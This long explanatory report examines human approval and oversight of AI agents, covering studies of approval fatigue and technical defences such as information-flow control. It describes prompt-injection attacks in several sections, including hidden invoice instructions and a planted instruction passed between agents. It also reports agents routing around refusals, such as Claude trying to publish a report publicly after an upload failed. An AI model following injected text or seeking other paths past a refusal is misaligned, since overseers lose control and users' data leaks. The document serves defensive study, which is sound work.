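A buyer who pays has agreed to the price, even if an agent spent the evening trying to persuade him. Deployers rely heavily on this kind of agreement. They tell people what an agent does, ask for permission, and often have someone approve its actions before it takes them.

### Notice, consent, approval and supervision

Notice means telling people what an agent will do, for example that it will read their messages and keep them for a year. It gives people no power to change what the agent does.

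Consent is a person's agreement to something that would otherwise wrong them. It is informed if they understand the terms that matter. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that continuing to use a service can count as a choice under the "notice and choice" approach of US privacy law. They favour a stricter standard, which requires proof that the person understood the important terms.

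When single actions need approval, the agent pauses before a step, such as sending an email, and an overseer allows or refuses it. Under standing supervision, the overseer watches the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator combined the two. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, and its "watch mode" required a person to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

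People also oversee an agent's work before it starts and after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers setting limits in advance, drafting plans with an agent, and correcting its output.

### The argument for a human in the loop

Many deployers argue that an agent is safe because a human has to approve what it does, and some laws require human oversight. The argument has five premises:

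1. The person sees what matters about the action.
2. The person understands what it will do.
3. The person has time to consider it.
4. The person has the authority to stop it.
5. The person shares the interests of everyone the action affects.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each premise held for 90% of harmful actions, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59% of them (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

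### Seeing what matters

A permission prompt usually shows only the agent's next step, but the reason to refuse may be something that happened several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor the totals from some invoices and nothing else. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user would expect that recipient and file name, and the prompt doesn't show that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

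They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's stated rules. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
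| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing it may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one harmful request in four. They judged invented tasks, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own invoices. But half the requests were harmful, which probably made them more alert than someone who meets one bad request in thousands.

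Approval prompts can be uninformative even when the harm lies in the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often user review prevented it.

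Overseers may also assume that all is well when they see no warning. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an agent to write short programs. The researchers told them that the automatic checks on these programs covered only basic functions. Participants still missed 43 of the 71 defects that the checks did not catch, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

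A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

Continuous supervision lets people see more of the process, but the agent may move too fast for them to follow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 17 recorded instances, supervisors missed the manipulative design because of the agent's pace or the limits of the screen.

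### Project Deal

People can also overlook a loss after it has happened. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees for a week-long market in second-hand goods. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could intervene during the trading or approve a deal, an arrangement Anthropic doesn't recommend for real deployments.

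The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods. The employees answered a survey about all four markets before they learned which was real or how the markets differed.

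In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average, and the median price across all the markets was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices, so it is not clear that better instructions would make up for a weaker model.

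The employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

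Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realize they are worse off. Or they may have noticed and not minded, since what someone ends up with can matter more than a few dollars. Either way, asking owners to approve each deal would probably not have closed the gap. An owner who sees an offer of $38 for a broken bike can't tell that a different agent would have got $65. Approval would have caught simpler mistakes, though, such as when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

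The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they traded inexpensive things with colleagues using money the company had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. People might look harder at a deal for a car, or at any deal with a stranger. A stranger's agent might also press its advantage harder, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive.

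### Understanding an agent one helped to design

People who help to build an agent may understand it better. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that would represent them on household energy. Each participant answered a survey about their values and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of that person. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected their descriptions and tried their agents on sample questions. If an agent misrepresented someone, Fell updated the description with what that person had said and repeated the test. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

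The participants and their agents then answered a new set of questions separately. Some agents took the same side as their owner on every question, while others disagreed on nearly all of them. The agents' answers were much more alike than the people's. No agent chose the neutral option, although people sometimes did. One question was about a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was for the proposal and the owner against it. Participants could not have spotted this pattern, because each of them had seen only their own agent.

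Fell argues that taking part in the design can itself make people trust an agent too much. Participants recognized details from their own lives in the agent's answers, and most saw it eventually get things right before the interview ended. They may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped make it. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

The study had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because people had few settled views on energy and might have answered differently on another day. But the result is a reason to doubt approvals that rest on a few successful trials. The agents did worst on electric cars, which the interviews had not covered.

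### Two hundred requests a day

If an agent asks its overseer for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds, the overseer spends 67 minutes a day on approvals. That is a lot of time for poor protection, because the people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment who took a median of 16 seconds approved more than half of the harmful requests. At 33 seconds, the median for the best prompt, the same 200 requests would take an hour and 50 minutes.

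Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were checking the prompts, the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

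The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer with 200 prompts a day would see 50 dangerous ones in a year of 250 working days. At the testers' rate, they would approve about 43 of them.

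According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. The Decoder reported earlier usage data showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

This growing freedom could reflect well-founded trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A learning agent that treats each approval as evidence of what its owner wants will also learn from approvals the owner gave without reading the request.

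In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects over about seven months. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

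Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, since it needs fewer corrections. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved only 42% of the time, while many Claude Code users approve nearly everything. Perhaps this is because the reviewers were judging a finished piece of work rather than one command among hundreds.

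### The power to stop an agent

An overseer who spots a problem also has to be able to stop it, which nobody could do in Project Deal. Elsewhere, refusing usually takes one click, but it may block only one way of reaching the goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Similarly, when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic check blocked it. An overseer who refuses one command therefore also has to recognize later attempts to reach the same goal.

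Some overseers have only formal authority. An employee may be allowed to refuse any action, but has a reason not to refuse if their manager counts completed tasks. At other times, no overseer is available. Kochar and colleagues describe an agent that completes a purchase overnight while its owner is offline. Under their rule, an agent without permission for a decision must hold it for the owner or decline to act. This protects the owner but gives up some of the convenience of an agent that works overnight.

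### Whose consent it is

An owner can't consent for a friend, because a person's consent gives up only their own claims. If Ben emails his friend Ana in confidence about his debts, and she later lets an agent read her mailbox, he still has a claim that she keep this to herself. A parent can sometimes consent for a child, and Ben could authorize Ana to decide for him, but she doesn't gain that authority by connecting her mailbox to an agent.

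A deployer might argue that counterparts consent by continuing the conversation with the agent. That consent would be informed only if they knew that they were writing to an agent and what it would do with their messages. They would also need a reasonable alternative. A tenant whose landlord takes repair requests only through an agent has notice but little choice. Bystanders such as Ben usually have neither, because nobody tells them that the agent exists.

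Approval doesn't fill this gap, because owners approve actions with their own interests in mind. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. A seller has good reason to approve the higher price. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If these effects add up, a buyer pays $5.13 more when the seller has the stronger agent than when the buyer does.

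Interests can also differ within a home. Each of Fell's agents represented one person, but energy decisions often affect a whole household. One participant opposed a tariff proposal because a sick child might be unable to get warm. The participant's agent supported the proposal, though with strong safeguards. The child's protection depended on an adult thinking of the problem, because the agent alone would have voted for the proposal.

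### What companies let people control

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 large technology and AI companies. They had considered four other companies, but these had no suitable products. They drew partly on this audit to develop a taxonomy of the choices people should have over agents. The table pairs each of the taxonomy's five categories with a control from the audit. The totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

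| Category | What the user decides | Example of a control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether an agent may be there at all, or run in the background | Stop unprompted suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |
| Collection | What it may collect and keep | Prevent the product from keeping submitted material | 19 of 30 |
| Secondary use | Whether the company may use the data for other purposes, share it or have staff read it | Opt out of review by people | 6 of 30 |
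| Persistence | Whether the agent may stay after finishing its task | Revoke its access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Autonomy | Which decisions it may make alone | Require approval before it acts | 19 of 28 |

Companies were thus much more willing to let users approve actions than to let them stop staff from reading their data. Kochar and colleagues audited the companies' documents and did not test whether the controls work. Some controls do less than their names suggest. For example, Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, and Gemini keeps "temporary" ones for 72 hours. Only 40% of the settings had a documented default, so users often can't tell what happens if they do nothing.

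A control can also cover only part of a system. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes. In one, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites and passed on its user's privacy preference to each. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the visits, but the log kept by the agent's provider hardly changed.

All of these controls are for users, administrators or developers. The audit covered only controls of that kind, so some companies may offer controls to counterparts or bystanders that it missed. But the taxonomy is also built around the wishes of the agent's user. Ben can't tell Ana's agent to ignore his old emails. In principle, a preference could travel with an email, as it does between the prototype's agents, but Ana's deployer would have to agree to respect it. More settings would also mean more decisions for people who already click through too many.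 Kochar and colleagues warn against repeating the web's flood of cookie banners.

### Where approval works

Most of the evidence against human approval concerns frequent prompts about obscure steps. Defenders of approval can accept that evidence and still argue that approval works for actions that are rare, irreversible and easy to understand. People have time to consider each request when requests are rare, checking an irreversible action beforehand is worth the delay, and a short prompt can show what matters about an action that is easy to understand.

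*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which an agent asks for approval before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope, but can go ahead with low-risk browsing that is logged and checked later. If this reduced 200 requests a day to five, an overseer could spend two minutes on each, or ten minutes a day in total. A prompt asking Robb whether Muse could give his address to a particular buyer for a pickup that evening would have met all three conditions.

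Some evidence from ordinary use supports the defenders of human approval. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those users may have changed their minds rather than spotted a problem, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has made the automatic check the default.

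*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of whole plans as one way to reduce fatigue. The weakness is that an overseer approves a plan before the agent has read the documents it will work from. In the invoice example, the plan would have been to send totals to the auditor, and any user would have approved it.

Human approval also depends on which actions trigger a request. An agent that misclassifies a harmful action as harmless won't ask about it. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a separate monitor to decide when to ask, based on where each file's contents came from rather than the agent's own account. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's rules. When it could also block actions, the share of test runs in which one agent did something harmful fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the overseer gets no warning about violations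 the monitor misses.

Losses like those in Project Deal don't meet the defenders' conditions. They were a few dollars each, they could recur with every sale, and no single offer revealed them. Finding them requires comparing many sales by different agents, which a deployer can do but an owner looking at one prompt can't.

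## Technical limits on what agents see, remember and do

Asking Robb before his address goes to a buyer protects him only if Muse has no other way to give it out. In September, Muse could also give it out through a reply template. Suppose a deployer redesigns the keyboard sale so that a buyer gets the address only after the seller has confirmed that buyer and that pickup. To enforce this rule, the deployer has to limit what the agent sees, passes on, does and learns.

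### Showing the agent less

An agent can't leak data it never received. In the AgentLeak tests, most of the sensitive items that agents could see were unnecessary for the task. An agent negotiating the sale of a keyboard needs the description, the photos, the lowest acceptable price and the neighbourhood, but not the street address, the mailbox or the calendar.

Few owners will decide item by item what an agent needs for a task. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter, run by trusted local software, that scores each item for sensitivity and for how necessary it is to the task. It then passes the item on, hides its value but leaves its place visible, or removes it. On 662 test cases, the filter cut the agent's exposure to sensitive, irrelevant information by 89.9% and kept about 12% of all items. Because it removes items by a fixed threshold, it adapts only partly when the task changes. If a buyer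 asks whether the building has a lift, for example, an agent using such a filter may have to ask the seller.

*AOHP* (2026), a design for operating systems, replaces private text with references before the agent sees it. A selling agent could write "Pickup is at HOME_ADDRESS", and a trusted part of the system would fill in the street address when sending the message. Nobody can extract the address by questioning the agent, because the address isn't in the model's input. The deployer then has to secure only the part of the system that replaces the references with private text.

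Each buyer should also get a separate context. If two buyers share a context and one mentions a disability, no technical barrier keeps that information out of the other's conversation. Separation weakens the agent's bargaining position, since it can't use one buyer's offer to seek a better one from another. To reduce this problem, the software could pass along only the best offer so far, without identifying the buyer. An employer could set up a shared assistant the same way, with a separate context for each employee and a common store for project dates.

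### Masking details over a long conversation

Owners reveal things to their own agents too, and the model often runs on another company's computers. A filter that checks each message separately can miss a profile that builds up over many harmless-looking messages. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes software that sits between the user and the model and keeps a running list of the kinds of personal detail the user has mentioned. After each message it computes a score,

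Σ w(v) · (1 + 0.3 · d(v)),

where the sum runs over the kinds of detail so far, w(v) is a sensitivity weight and d(v) is the number of other kinds on the list. A name has weight 0.6, a location 0.5 and an employer 0.3. A name and a city together score (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 = 1.43. Adding the employer brings the score to 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24.

Once the score reaches a threshold (2.0 in the main test), CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones and sends the model that version. It restores the real details in the model's reply before the user reads it. CAMP never sends bank account or social security numbers.

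Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations of 7 to 10 turns, about health, hiring, finance and everyday matters. An ordinary filter let three to six kinds of detail through in each, and Panjwani reports that CAMP let none through. That can't be true throughout every conversation, because CAMP sends messages unmasked until the score reaches the threshold. In the everyday conversation, the score had reached at least 1.5 by turn 3, which requires at least two kinds of detail. The threshold was 2.0, so CAMP didn't start masking until turn 5. By then the model's host had received the real details, and rewriting the conversation history doesn't remove them from the host's logs.

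The comparison also favors CAMP. CAMP finds personal details with the same tool as the ordinary filter, plus some extra patterns, so a filter that replaced every detail as soon as it appeared would have hidden most of them sooner. CAMP's advantage is that the model keeps the real context for longer. CAMP misses hints, such as a description of a workplace that doesn't name the employer.

In the keyboard sale, masking would protect Robb from the model's host but not from the buyer. If the model offered a pickup at the invented address, the software would replace it with Robb's real one and send the message. To prevent that, the system would have to check who will receive the message before sending it.

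### Labels and a fixed check

"Allow Always" was what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls a gate, which determines whether an agent may use a tool but doesn't control what then flows through it. Information-flow control tracks the data itself. Each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Before the agent sends or does anything important, an ordinary program checks the labels against a rule. The program doesn't consult the model, so a buyer can't get past the check by persuading the model.

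Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without any attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply may go only to people who could read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The program therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own.

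One of the most developed systems of this kind is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft. With FIDES underneath, the redesigned sale could go like this:

1. Robb enters his address. The software labels it as trusted and readable only by Robb.
2. A buyer writes, "I'll take it for $50. Where do you live?" The software labels the message as untrusted and readable by Robb and the buyer. It stores the text in a variable, and the model that plans the agent's actions sees only the variable's name.
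3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and fills in a form: offer, 50; wants address, yes. An attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a number or a "yes".
4. The planning model reads the form and drafts a reply that accepts the offer and includes the variable holding the address.
5. The checking program finds that the draft contains data only Robb may read and that it is going to the buyer. It holds the message and asks Robb.
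6. Robb confirms, and the program releases that one message.

The variables keep the agent usable. If the planning model had read the address itself, everything it wrote afterwards would be labelled "Robb only", and the program would hold back even a reply like "Yes, it's still available."

The approval in the last step covers a single message. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) considered letting an agent relabel private data as shareable but decided against it, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. The same objection applies to "Allow Always".

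The sale needs a stricter rule than the usual one. FIDES normally releases data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that the second condition lets data reach unauthorized readers as long as no attacker influenced the decision. This is convenient when an owner tells the agent to send a file. But no attacker was involved in Muse's case, and with the buyer's words stored in a variable, an agent could meet the second condition and send the address by mistake. For the address, the deployer should drop that condition and require a permitted reader or a fresh confirmation.

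The check also works only on data that somebody has labelled. Microsoft added FIDES to its agent software as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. Robb's address was in a reply template, and if nobody had labelled that template, the program would have let the message through.

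### What the check costs

AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work, includes attacks planted in emails, files and web pages. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped all of these attacks when its rules were on. With the rules off, attacks got through even though FIDES still hid the text in variables.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the rules and can look for a plan that complies with them. They counted how often each design would have to ask a person for approval. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs, were:

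| Design | Tasks finished with no approval | Approvals needed across all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and check only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels save people a lot of work compared with being asked every time, but agents restricted by them complete fewer tasks than unrestricted agents. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which designs of this kind reduced task completion by up to 30%.

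No attack succeeded in these AgentDojo tests, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would stop every attack the check referred for approval. Anthropic's testers, however, refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. A deployer who doesn't trust people to do better can have the program block actions that would otherwise be referred for approval, and the o3-mini agent then finishes 59% of its tasks. People may examine requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but this experiment can't show that because it had no human approvers.

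On a second benchmark, which used imitations of the GitLab and Reddit websites, attacks diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. These tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without reading what other users have written.

Prudentia also lets an owner vouch for a document. An email listing ten chores then needs one approval instead of ten, but that approval also covers an eleventh chore if someone has hidden one in the email.

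### When one agent instructs another

The selling agent might pass its replies to a separate messaging agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested such arrangements with CaMeL, a design related to FIDES. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the agent's whole program of actions before any outside text arrives. That text can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new step.

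Agents that take instructions only from their user can still be manipulated through the messages they pass to each other. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague called Julie. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both ignored this instruction, but the coordinator copied it, along with the summary, into its order to a third agent. Although each agent followed its own rules, the third treated the whole order as coming from its user and sent the extra email.

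Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If any agent in a hierarchy can read untrusted data, and agents can include results in their instructions to one another, then some ordinary request will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their remedy splits each order to an agent into an instruction, which may contain nothing that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. In the sale, the messaging agent would get "Send the attached text to the attached recipient", with the buyer's words only in the attachment.

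They ran 949 attacks against systems built on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with the two-part orders. Most of the successes without protection were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (where 36.1% of attacks succeeded) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because these attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers in a large public competition found some that worked on every frontier model tested.

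Protecting each agent lowered completion of ordinary tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and the two-part orders lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the two losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early, as when an agent learns halfway through that it needs a step its program doesn't contain. Some agents also asked for data on one period, received data on another, and continued without addressing the mismatch. The current software can lose track of a label when untrusted data affects a value only indirectly, by determining which branch the program takes.

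### Training agents to be discreet

Rules need labels, and a great deal of what people say to agents has none. The alternative is to train the model to respect context by itself. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, did this with a chain of three agents, in which one drafts a message, one criticizes the draft and one revises it. In training, each agent wrote four versions of its part, so every task produced 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 final messages. Another model judged what share of the secrets each message leaked, L, and how helpful it was, H, both from 0 to 1. In one of the settings they tried, the reward was

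- 0.3 + 0.7H², if the message leaked nothing;
- −min(√L + H², 1), if it leaked anything.

A message that leaks nothing scores 1 if it is fully helpful and 0.3 if it is useless. A message that reveals one of four secrets scores −1 if it is fully helpful and −0.5 if it is useless, so the system can never raise its score by leaking a little in order to help more. Each earlier draft or criticism gets the average score of the messages that came from it. Training then makes the better-scoring versions more likely.

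Cheng and colleagues trained on 394 scenarios and tested on 99 others, with ten answers to each. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the results were:

| Method | Answers that leaked | Scenarios with a leak in at least one of ten answers | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.0% | 57.6% | 0.84 |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 17.3% | 49.5% | 0.83 |
| Other models screen for private details | 23.7% | 64.6% | 0.87 |
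| PrivAct | 11.4% | 46.5% | 0.86 |

The headline reduction of 12.3 percentage points that Cheng and colleagues report compares PrivAct with the screening method. Compared with no protection, the reduction is 8.6 points. They call the screening method "information flow control", but models make its decisions, so its poor result is not evidence against a fixed check such as the one in FIDES.

The judge in that table was itself Mistral-7B. When GPT-4o judged the same methods, PrivAct's leak rate in this setting was 21.0%, compared with 28.8% with no protection, and its helpfulness dropped from 0.71 to 0.47. Part of the gain may therefore come from messages that contain less information. Training also carried over unevenly to Mireshghallah and colleagues' meeting test. With the trained agents, Mistral's error rate on meeting summaries fell from 95% to 80% or 68%, depending on which agent wrote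 them. But Qwen3-4B's error rate on action items stayed at 80% or rose to 85%.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri train for discretion in another way, by adding a penalty for information. The agents minimize

task loss + Σᵢ βᵢ I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ),

where I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) is the mutual information between agent i's output and its secret, and βᵢ sets how much privacy counts. Nobody can compute that quantity exactly for a language model. They train a second network to tell real pairs of output and secret from shuffled ones, and then train the agent to make the two hard to tell apart. The penalty is only as good as this second network, since a leak that it fails to notice costs the agent nothing.

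### Rules or judgement

The case for an enforced rule over an agent's judgement is that the agent makes its judgement in a conversation the attacker controls. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a carefully designed prompt that told an agent to check the identity of anyone requesting information and to get consent from the person concerned. The attacks the prompt was built to resist extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items. Three new attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6%, mostly because the agent never recognized them as requests for information. In one, the attacker invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, the attacker asked it to tidy up a list of true and false records, and the entries it declined to delete showed which were true. In the third, the attacker made the request through one channel and collected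 the answer through another.

The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share, whatever the agent takes the task to be. Agents using it leaked between 0 and 3.3% of items in all the tests and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still uses a model to judge whether a proposed message gives away a protected record. That model sees only the record and the message, so the attacker can't argue with it, but it can make mistakes. The tests didn't cover prompt injection.

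The argument for relying on judgement is that nobody can write all the rules. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters can't handle privacy on their own, because people disagree about what counts as a violation and an agent has to work out how much information is enough for the purpose. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* adds that a single instruction can lead an agent across several services, so its designers may not know in advance which norms will apply. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists three ways agents disclose too much: they give more detail than the task needs, write where too many people can read, or leave out the forbidden fact but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it. Checking recipients works well against the second, but the third depends on what the recipient already knows. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) therefore proposes judging each item along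 its whole path through a group of agents and keeping a record of what every recipient has already received.

The keyboard sale needs both fixed rules and the model's judgement. The address is a single known string with an obvious rule, so leaving it to the model's discretion gains nothing. But suppose the agent tells a buyer, "I'm away until nine." The message doesn't mention the address, but a buyer who already has it would learn that the flat is empty. If the agent took this fact from Robb's calendar, a label on the calendar data could keep it from being shared, but if Robb mentioned it in passing in an unlabelled chat, the only safeguard would be the model's judgement.

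*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues for checking every message between agents against the norms of contextual integrity. This would make the rules more sensitive to context, though someone would still have to write the norms. Where a leak would be serious and the norm is clear, the evidence favours an enforced rule over trained discretion. Even in PrivAct's best results, a large share of scenarios have a leak after ten tries, and a persistent buyer can try more than ten times. Trained discretion is still useful where no rule applies, and Cheng and colleagues recommend using PrivAct alongside other safeguards.

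### Permissions that run out

A confirmation is worth little if anyone can give it or if it lasts for ever. Ash, the agent that obeyed a stranger who had taken its owner's name, needed authority tied to an account number and not to a name. Robb's "Allow Always" had no end date. In the redesigned sale, his confirmation would create a permission with narrow terms:

- given by: Robb's account, unlocked on his own phone;
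- action: send the home address;
- recipient: the account that made the accepted offer;
- uses: one;
- expires: at ten that evening.

If the buyer cancels and another takes his place, the permission doesn't carry over. The program could also wait until half an hour before the pickup to send the address, so that buyers who drop out earlier never learn it. Until then, buyers get only the neighbourhood, which is enough to plan the trip.

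The same program can enforce a minimum price. If Robb sets it at $60, the tool for accepting offers rejects $50, however persuasive the buyer has been. The false "Yep I'm here!" is harder to prevent. The program could allow a standard arrival message only after Robb taps a button, but an agent that can write freely can make the same claim in other words.

An agent that makes purchases needs a limit on total spending. A cap of $50 per purchase still allows $1,000 in a day of 20 purchases. Five agents with $100 each can spend $500 unless they draw on a shared budget. A total limit doesn't stop fraud, but it caps how much the owner can lose.

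A delay before an irreversible step lets the owner cancel it if they notice in time. Suppose Robb looks at his phone at random moments, once every two hours on average. The chance that he looks during a ten-minute delay is 1 − e^(−10/120), or 8%. For a two-hour delay it is 63%, but by then the buyer may have found another keyboard. A short delay therefore helps little unless an alert gets the owner's attention.

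A request for approval should show what the owner needs to know. AOHP's requests state where the data comes from, what it is for, where it is going and what will happen as a result. This part of the redesign has the most direct evidence from people, since Hossain and colleagues' 80 volunteers approved far fewer harmful requests when the prompt included such facts. CAMP, FIDES, FlowSeal and PrivAct have been tested on benchmarks and invented conversations, but not with buyers and sellers.

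All these limits apply only within the system that enforces them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, and find that at each step more of the controls are beyond the deployer's reach. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so it could enforce every term of Robb's permission up to the moment of release. If the buyer's agent belongs to another company, "delete after pickup" is only a request, because that company decides how long to keep the address.

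### Limits on learning

The selling agent will also change with experience, and it could learn to bypass the redesign. In the earlier example, an agent learned from only 21 one-star ratings to stop asking owners before it agreed to a pickup. The deployer can fix that choice in the program so that learning can't change it. For choices the agent should learn, the deployer can pool ratings, count each completed sale once, and test each new version before putting it into use, so that no single user's feedback changes the agent directly.

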